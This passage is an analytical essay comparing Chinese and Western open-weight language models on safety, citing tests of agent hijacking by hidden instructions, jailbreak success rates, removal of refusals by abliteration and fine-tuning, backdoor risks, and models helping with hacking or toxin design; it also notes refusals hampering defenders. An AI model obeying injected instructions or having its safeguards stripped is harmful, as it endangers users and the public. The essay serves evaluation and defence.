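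Resistance to agent hijacking also still matters, because an attacker who emails a company's agent can't alter the copy of the model on the company's server. The attacker can download the same model and practise on it until he finds wording that works, but he can do that with any open model, whatever its origin.

Users can weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training, often without standard tests detecting it. A hospital that chose a Western model for its safety might make it less safe by training it on the hospital's records. The hospital would need to test its own version, because the developer's results are from before that training.

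Removing refusals also does little about censorship or backdoors. Readers won't try to correct an omission they don't notice. Editing the weights to stop refusals may leave a planted behaviour untouched, because the person editing them doesn't know that it exists or what triggers it. A Western model could therefore be safer or less safe than a Chinese one on either point, even if both models' safeguards are easy to remove.

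If safeguards are easy to remove, the developer's conduct matters more, because deciding whether to publish is its last reliable control. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before deciding whether to release it. According to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations, so outsiders couldn't tell how carefully either company had considered the risk.

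## The case for judging each model and its deployment, not its country

A company that wants to use an open-weight model can test it, decide which systems and data it can access, and check its output. People who hold the third view think these choices matter much more than where the developer is based. A model that drafts replies for an employee to read is a small risk and one that can move money on its own is a large risk, whether the developer is in China or California.

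As with any downloaded model, a company that runs Qwen on its own server keeps its customers' messages away from the developer.

The company can also treat whatever the model writes as untrusted. Suppose a travel firm lets a model propose refunds. A short conventional program, which the model can't alter, pays a refund only if it is under $200 and goes back to the card used for the booking. If a customer hides instructions in a complaint and gets the model to propose sending $5,000 to a different card, the program blocks the payment, whether the model is Chinese or American.

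A rule against Chinese models would also treat alike models that differ a good deal. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026) that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had all cut the offensive hacking capabilities of recent models. They also reported that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

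Buyers can't always tell where a model came from, either. Rakuten AI 3.0 was launched as Japan's largest model, with some government funding, but its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

### How three American companies use Chinese models

The most detailed account of such deployments comes from two committees that distrust them, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026). They spent seven months examining why American companies adopt Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, gave them documents and briefings.

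Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb told House investigators that proprietary models gave it "limited flexibility". In a statement that Reuters obtained, it said it mostly uses American models and runs its few Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers, which keep its data separate (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). The committees accept that this arrangement makes customers' data much less likely to go straight to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

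DoorDash chooses models by task. Its automatic code reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to a post by co-founder Andy Fang described in HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs.

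Its precautions, which Uren quotes, don't depend on who made the model:

- DoorDash treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted", much as the travel firm does with refunds.
- It checks model files with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes the code. DoorDash can therefore detect tampering after the developer published the file, but not anything the developer planted earlier.
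- It allows only secure file formats. Some older formats can carry programs that run as soon as someone loads the model.
- It uses overlapping guardrails, so that one can fail without leaving the system unprotected.

Anysphere went further and built Composer 2, the main in-house model in Cursor, by doing additional training on a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the base model. Anysphere has since told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That reason has little to do with how Kimi behaves. A company can think a model is safe and still drop it because Washington might ban it or Beijing might withhold the next version. Anysphere also has a new owner, SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models.

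### The risks the committees name

The chairmen's main worry is dependence. They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. They expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because anyone can rename a model and build it into another product. They also point out that new Chinese licences require some large customers to negotiate separate agreements.

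A company can depend on a model that works perfectly, so dependence can be expensive without being dangerous. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately.

The committees also warn that Chinese developers are giving powerful hacking tools to everyone. They point to an attacker who breached several banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cite, he used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is a serious harm, but a bank that had banned every Chinese model from its own offices would have been just as exposed, so the attack has no bearing on whether a company should use Qwen to answer its customers.

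The remaining risk is that a Chinese model will harm the company that runs it. Uren finds this part of the report vague, though he is reassured that companies such as DoorDash already plan for problems that tests might miss.

His criticism of the general warning is fair, but the committees also give one specific example. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company can test for this by asking the same model for the same program with and without the sensitive phrase.

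Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar have judged models both by origin and by use. In April they said that American firms using Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026)). In July they told DoorDash that companies had practical reasons to choose Chinese models and asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to a statement from the House Homeland Security Committee.

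The committees' final recommendations consider both a model's origin and its use. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A power company couldn't let a Chinese model control its grid, but a delivery company could still use one to review code. They also call for systematic testing of Chinese models, which would be less useful if origin alone determined a model's risk.

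### A model that helps defenders

Clem Delangue's claim that open models strengthen defenders also depends on judging a model by its use. Hugging Face analysed the July 2026 attack with a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests, and none of the biology tasks that could have helpful or harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

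That is a bad result for GLM-5.2 by most safety standards, but it made the model useful to Hugging Face's investigators, who were getting refusals from American models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* also says that guardrails can prevent people from using a closed model to find and patch security holes.

The episode doesn't refute Papadatos's reply that hospitals adapt more slowly than attackers. Hugging Face employs people who know how models work and could turn to a new one in the middle of an emergency, which few hospitals could do. The episode also doesn't show that defenders need Chinese models in particular. A Western open model with the same skill and as few refusals would probably have done just as well, and would have been equally available to attackers.

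### Replies from China

Chinese officials present open models as benefiting everyone. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi went on to ask for "security and controllability", and argues that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance these with openness. Some observers nonetheless took the speech as unconditional support for open releases.

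Chinese commentators often answer American safety complaints by questioning the motives behind them. After Dario Amodei called in September for AI companies to slow development, the state newspaper China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Another state newspaper, Global Times, quoted industry experts who called the DoorDash inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026)). The Chinese Embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicising trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

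Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium China, thinks these replies make Beijing look more dismissive than it is. She believes China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. China has also begun to argue that American bans on distillation are an unfair trade practice.

The accusation of self-interest has some merit, but Chinese companies have commercial interests too, and no one can tell from a company's motive whether a model obeys hidden instructions. Chinese developers who speak directly about the risks sound much like American ones. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm".

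China's government is also starting to sort models by what they can do. In October its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and the draft could also restrict "world-leading" language models. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open releases, and that it would probably keep the details secret. Even careful companies abroad would then have trouble checking their own copies for the flaw.

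### What containment and testing miss

A company's precautions protect its own systems, but the model's output often goes elsewhere. Cursor's customers put the code it writes into their own products. If Composer 2 wrote code with a security hole, the hole would be in the customer's software, where no control on Anysphere's servers could reach it. Before the independent developer's discovery, even customers who review the code carefully didn't know to look up tests of Kimi K2.5.

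Disclosure would help customers judge individual models. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters. Customers would learn the model's country, but not necessarily which model it was or what it was allowed to do. The House committees propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in an AI product. If the list named the base model and version, customers could look up test results for that model.

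The evidence that companies are careful is also weak, because it comes from large companies (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere) describing their own conduct to congressional investigators. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, expects companies and utilities to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). He offers no figures, but a start-up with two programmers and no security staff is unlikely to have DoorDash's overlapping guardrails.

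Even at DoorDash, those guardrails cover only part of the company. In December 2026, DoorDash disclosed that intruders had used "AI tools" to access customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, according to CNN's *DoorDash says customer data exposed in AI-assisted breach* (2026). It has not linked the breach to any model it runs.

Containment also gets harder as a model's job gets broader. The refund rule is easy to write because the travel firm knows which refunds are proper. An assistant that reads and answers a manager's email is much harder to contain, because no simple rule separates the messages she would want to send from those a hijacker wants sent.

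Some errors don't involve an action that a program could block. If a model leaves the most important complaint out of a summary, nothing looks wrong. Checking all of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries at one minute each would take about 520 people working eight-hour days. Checking a random 1% would take about five. If one summary in 10,000 had a particular fault, 25 a day would have it, and the sample would include one about every four days. The checkers would still have to recognise the fault, and to spot an omission they would have to go back to the original call.

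Random sampling works poorly against a backdoor, because the trigger may never turn up in the sample. Running a model locally doesn't solve this either. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, notes that local models are somewhat safer than hosted ones but may still behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained them. So even a company that tests and contains its models well has some reason to consider who made them.

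## How Chinese and Western models behave as released

Companies that leave a downloaded model's refusals unchanged need to know how it behaves as released. Government institutes, non-profits and universities have tested this many times since 2025. In the most quoted tests, the Chinese models did much worse than the American ones, but those tests mostly compared a downloadable Chinese model with American models that are not available to download.

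### DeepSeek in 2025

The best-known comparison came from CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST. In September 2025 it published tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

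CAISI also tested agents built on the models in a simulated environment, where an attacker tried to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

The rates behind that ratio were high, unlike 1.2% against 0.1%, where the same ratio would make a tiny difference look large. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts and the leading American model in none.

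Of the four American models, only gpt-oss has public weights, so only its results are evidence about Western open models. NIST's summary pools them with the others'. If the 8% is a simple average over all four models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of the requests, about a third of R1-0528's rate, and it reached 32% only if the other three refused every request. CAISI also found that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. R1-0528 and gpt-oss came out within three months of each other, so this is a reasonably fair comparison between two open models, and the American one did better.

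Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored versions of open models, dismisses CAISI's evaluation in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* as "a political hit piece disguised as science". He objects that CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon, which he says would have shown that open models in general have fewer safety layers. He overlooks that CAISI tested gpt-oss, but he is right that one American open model is a small sample.

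Hartford also calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gives no figures. This doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI, because a model can resist a well-known jailbreak and still be broken quickly by a professional. Hartford attributes DeepSeek's poor scores to a smaller safety budget, which is plausible, but a company that runs the model gets the same weaknesses whatever caused them.

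### GLM-5.2 in 2026

By July 2026, the results for one Chinese model looked quite different. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers hijacking, hacking requests and biology, and the results vary a lot across these three areas.

To test hijacking, CAISI put each model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. The attacker had four possible goals and three places to hide instructions. For each combination, CAISI chose the strongest of 31 public attacks and measured how well it worked on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

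Public attacks are a weak test, because a developer may have trained its model against them. CAISI learned this from Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks far better than its predecessor but was much easier to hijack once CAISI developed new ones for it. So when CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it also ran a program that kept inventing and refining attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one attacker goal and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. CAISI describes the set-up of only two other open models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and both are Chinese.

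CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model must build a working attack on a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 worked on all ten without refusing, over as many as 300 messages per task. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive hacking when the user doesn't state a malicious purpose.

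The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. This is compatible with the preceding result if SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, described technical work without announcing a crime. If a company put GLM-5.2 behind a public chatbot, the model would probably refuse criminals who reveal their intent and help those who don't.

GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer would count against a model as much as a detailed right one.

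### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 even more quickly. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before it planned to publish the weights. The institutes asked K3 to build exploits and to attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from doing either. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs.

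The test network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to break into. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The institutes had switched off the American companies' system-level safeguards to measure skill, so the test doesn't show whether the American models would have refused the same work in normal use. It does show that K3, as Moonshot then served it, would try to hack a network when told to, though with less skill than the strongest closed models.

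### Why the American comparators matter

In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI tested Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, with the companies' classifiers running. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without classifiers.

Suppose an American and a Chinese model each refuse 60 out of 100 harmful requests, but the American company also runs a classifier that blocks 35 of the 40 requests its model would have answered. A tester would find that the Chinese model answers 40 requests and the American product answers 5, even though the models themselves refuse equally often. If the American company published its weights, anyone could download the model and run it without the classifier, and it would answer 40.

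CAISI sensibly tested the Chinese models as a company would have them if it ran them itself. Its comparison suits a company deciding whether to rent Claude or run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but not one choosing between GLM-5.2 and Mistral Large 3, because both of those come without classifiers. CAISI warns that the Chinese developers' own hosted services might give different results, especially on safeguards and security.

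An experiment at Peking University suggests that a good filter can hide almost any difference between the models behind it. Quan, Hao and colleagues asked 32 models to design toxin proteins (*A Blind Spot in Alignment*, 2026) and used software to estimate how often a request produced a design that looked like a working toxin. For some models it was over 40% of the time. When the researchers put a small classifier in front of the models to screen requests, the figure fell to 0.5% or less for every model, including those that never refused anything. However, they trained the classifier themselves and tested it on their own benchmark, and a determined attacker would look for ways round it.

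A company that runs its own model can install such a filter. Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images, and Hartford recommends Meta's Llama Guard or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A company could therefore close some of the gap that CAISI measured, whichever country its main model came from, but it would have to set up the filter and keep it current.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was vulnerable to jailbreaks even through DeepSeek's official service, where any classifiers or other protections the company runs around the model would have been working. Far.ai's *Security Stress Test* reports that attacks through this service succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain it tried, and that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek's weakness seems to have lasted from the 2025 models into 2026, and missing classifiers don't fully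 explain it.

### Open models against open models

In a Peking University audit, Quan and colleagues sent the same 631 requests to downloadable models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The table shows some of the results. "Flagged" is the share of all requests that led to a protein the software classified as both plausible and toxic.

| Model | Country | Weights | Refused | Flagged |
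|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | US | public | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | US | public | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | France | public | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | public | 0.3% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | China | public | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| Kimi K2 | China | public | 0.2% | 22.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | China | public | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | closed | 6.7% | 50.7% |
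| GPT-5 | US | closed | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | closed | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The open models in the audit rarely refused. The average refusal rate was 1.2% for the nine Western open models and 2.1% for the ten Chinese ones, and the Chinese average falls to 0.9% without GLM-4.6. Quan and colleagues list GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 as closed because they used them through a hosted service, but both models have public weights. The difference in refusal rates is too small to justify preferring either country's models.

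The share of flagged designs depended mostly on how good the model was at biology. That is why gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model than most of the others, had the highest share among the open models, although it refused slightly more often than DeepSeek. On this narrow test, the leading American open model of 2025 would have been more useful to a poisoner than any Chinese open model in the audit. However, the result is a computer's estimate; nobody made the proteins, and many would probably not fold, work or be possible to deliver to a victim.

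The closed models vary just as much. Claude refused every request and Gemini 3 Flash refused almost none, though both come from American companies with large safety teams. Quan and colleagues think safety training teaches a model to recognise harmful language but often doesn't carry over to amino acid sequences. Developers who want their models to refuse harmful requests involving these sequences have to train for them specifically, and most have not.

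Results of jailbreak tests on ordinary text also don't divide neatly by country. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, 2026) tested more than 120 models with their providers' filters left on. On jailbreak resistance, scored out of 100, Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models got 98 to 99, Claude 4.5 got 98.5, GPT-5 90.2, Gemini 3 70.4 and DeepSeek-R1 51.8.

The comparison depends on which Chinese model is used. R1 does much worse than the American models, but Qwen3.5, an open Chinese family, matches the best closed American product. Qwen3.5 is much newer than R1, so some of that difference is probably progress over time. The test also uses published jailbreaks, so a high score may mean that the developer trained against them, as CAISI found with hijacking.

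Deniz and colleagues also found that the model another was derived from is a poor guide to the new model's behaviour. After distillation in which the developer never corrected the new model's own attempts, resistance to misleadingly worded prompts fell from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. A company that downloads a distilled version of a well-tested model, Western or Chinese, can't assume that the original's scores still apply.

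*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a smaller study that used human judges, compares models that handle both images and text, in American English and Mexican Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted jailbreaks best and Pixtral Large, from France's Mistral, did worst, with GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen Omni in between. The scenario in the prompt explained more of the variation than the model did, so testers who pick different prompts could easily rank the same models differently.

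### Hijacking by human attackers

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. The agents called software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 8,648 of 272,000 attempts succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Qwen, which was also tested, therefore did no worse than a leading closed model from Google.

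Even the best of these rates leaves a company at risk. If an attacker sends an agent 50 malicious emails, each as likely to work as the average attempt in the competition and independent of the others, the chance that at least one works is about 22% at Claude Opus 4.5's rate and about 99% at Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Choosing a better model delays a successful attack, but the company still needs to limit what the agent can do.

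CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on less robust ones, but the reverse was rare. Gray Swan published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model, which suggests that Qwen has some weaknesses the closed models lack. However, Qwen's overall rate of successful attacks was no higher than that of Google's Gemini, a closed model, so being closed did not guarantee resistance to hijacking.

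### Who decides what counts as harm

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, published a pilot benchmark in July 2026 based on nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open. Around a third of the responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity. Claude, a closed American model, and Falcon3, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. This ranking is hard to explain by nationality or openness alone.

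The pilot was an easy test, since each model got one question at a time, with no jailbreak and no second try after a refusal. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation has identified. Models helped between 17% and 42% of the time, depending on the purpose the user gave for the same request. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 similarly refused requests with an openly malicious purpose but helped with exploits when the user mentioned no such purpose.

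On *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for schools, Chinese models refused 94.7% to 99.7% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, while American models refused only 39.5% to 50.4%, the reverse of CAISI's headline result. This is partly because some of the requests involve region-specific harms, and American developers have little reason to train their models to refuse something that only Chinese rules forbid. But when the testers used adversarial prompts, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90.2%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%.

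A model can be very strict about a list of forbidden subjects and still be easy to trick. A school in China might reasonably choose one of the stricter models, while a bank in Ohio would care more about how hard a model is to trick. *ELBench* gives some support to the view that the American models are harder to trick.

### Can the government's results be trusted?

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese models, and CAISI's job also includes ensuring American dominance of international standards. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

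Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI in general doesn't follow from tests of one Chinese developer. CAISI was more careful. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, CAISI said that including a model did not imply it was better than any other, and that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". MeriTalk also points out that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, an American model known for generating misinformation and hateful language.

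The measurements look sound. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI explains which models ran with which safeguards, chose its hijacking attacks on one set of scenarios and scored them on another, and checked its installation by reproducing Z.ai's own results on two standard tests. It also published results favorable to GLM-5.2, including its perfect score against public hijacking attacks and its refusal of most malicious hacking requests. Far.ai, which doesn't work for the Commerce Department, got similar results on DeepSeek.

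Hartford's complaint that outsiders cannot reproduce CAISI's private tests is harder to dismiss. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also means outsiders have to trust CAISI's choice of questions. *Same Model, Different Weakness* shows how much that choice can matter.

The larger bias is in which models CAISI was told to examine. The Action Plan gave it a reason to examine each important Chinese release, but no comparable reason to examine Mistral Large 3 or Nemotron. As a result, the public knows a good deal about how DeepSeek and GLM behave under attack and much less about the Western open models that might replace them, so the overall impression could be lopsided even if every number is accurate.

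### The newest models

Z.ai worked with vetted security partners to check GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests, ExploitBench and CyberGym. Those scores measure how well GLM-5.3 can hack, not how often it refuses requests or how easily someone can hijack it.

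As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no independent safeguard tests of GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1, or of Western open models such as Beam 1.0 and Muse Glimmer. Anyone deciding between them has to guess from older versions, which is risky. GLM-5.2, for example, resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's 2025 models would have suggested for a Chinese release.

The missing experiment is simple. CAISI could download Beam, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1, run them on the same servers without classifiers, and attack them all in the same way. It could then repeat the test with the same classifier in front of each model, which is closer to how a careful company would use them.

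## What remains after safeguards are modified or removed

Some people alter an open-weight model to remove its refusals. Companies and hobbyists who fine-tune it for a particular task are far more numerous, and they may weaken its refusals accidentally. If a Western model is safer than a Chinese one only until someone alters it, that advantage doesn't hold against attackers and may not last for ordinary customers either.

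### Llama and Qwen without their refusals

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at Far.ai, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model families before and after removing their safeguards. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

They wanted to know how much each model knew and how willing it was to share it. To measure knowledge, they used a multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and computer security. It covers things a weapon-maker would need to know, but the questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To measure willingness, they sent each model 1,111 openly dangerous requests and counted how often it helped. Then they multiplied the two results:

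danger score = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests it helps with

The "safety gap" is how much a model's score rises when someone removes its refusals. A model that always refuses scores zero, however much it knows, while one that guesses on every question scores about 0.25, because each question has four possible answers.

For example, Llama-3.3-70B answered 82% of the biology questions correctly and helped with 18% of the dangerous biology requests, so it scored 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15. After abliteration, its accuracy was the same but it helped with 99% of the requests, so its score rose to 0.81. The table gives the same calculation for pairs of models of similar size.

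| Model | Country | Helped, as released | Helped, after abliteration | Danger score, as released | Danger score, after abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | US | 2% | 67% | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 75% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | US | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 43% | 99% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | US | 18% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.81 |
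| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 21% | 98% | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The two middle models show the effect of removing safeguards most clearly. As released, the American one was much safer, helping with almost none of the biology requests, while the Chinese one helped with 43%. After abliteration they had the same score, so Llama's advantage had consisted entirely of refusals. The two largest models differed little as released, and Meta's own models differed more from each other. Llama-3.1-70B helped with 39% of the biology requests as released, and the 405-billion-parameter version with 3%.

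Larger models were more dangerous once their safeguards were removed, because they knew more. They were often better at refusing beforehand too, so the safety gap, the difference between scores before and after removal, grew with size. In the Qwen family, the share of dangerous biology requests that a model helped with before removal fell from 75% at 1.5 billion parameters to 21% at 72 billion. A small gap can mislead, since Qwen2.5-1.5B has a gap of only 0.10 because it hardly refused anything to start with. The score after removal better reflects what an attacker could do with a model.

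Removing the refusals took only a server with eight high-end graphics cards for models of up to about 300 billion parameters. The abliterated models answered harmless trivia questions about as accurately as the originals. Fine-tuning on 51 examples typically lowered accuracy on those questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be far too big for that server, so fewer people could alter it, but it would take only one of them to post an altered version for others to use.

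The comparison covers only two model families, both from 2024. The score is also only a rough measure of danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A model can pass a multiple-choice test in virology and still give bad instructions for growing a virus. They did not want to publish a test with real weapons questions and expert answers, which could be misused.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

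Someone with money could go beyond removing refusals and train a model to be better at the harmful task itself. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the questions OpenAI wanted to answer, including whether attackers could bring the model up to the "High" level on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices real help in creating known biological threats.

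*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes an attacker who is technically skilled, has good training software and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's researchers took this role, using the company's best in-house training techniques, which few real attackers would have. They easily trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests, and it did about as well as before on general tests.

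They then trained it further on biology, with a web browser to help it, and compared it with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The results against the Chinese models were as follows:

- On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory know-how, gpt-oss did about as well as Kimi K2.
- At finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it was slightly better than DeepSeek.
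- On written questions about the stages of producing a biological threat, it was level with all three.
- At troubleshooting protocols that PhD biologists had used in their own labs and that nobody could look up online, it beat all three. It did so even before the extra training.

On four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered gpt-oss scored an average of three to five points higher than DeepSeek with a browser. It scored lower than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so this result counted in favour of publishing gpt-oss.

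Extra training on hacking made little difference. The original gpt-oss refused none of the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many tries on their own computer, but on a live system somebody would probably notice.

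Once altered, gpt-oss was about as useful in biology as the best Chinese models, and more useful on one test. But only gpt-oss got the extra training and the tools, so OpenAI says it underestimated what someone could get out of the others. This suited OpenAI's purpose, because if gpt-oss was barely ahead even with these advantages, publishing it would give attackers little. But the comparison doesn't show which model would be most dangerous if an attacker spent the same million dollars on each.

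The hacking results are also dated. Kimi K3 later completed a simulated network attack. It used a different network, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but repeating OpenAI's experiment on a late-2026 model might well produce more worrying results.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Ordinary fine-tuning, such as teaching a model to answer customers in a company's style, can weaken its refusals too.

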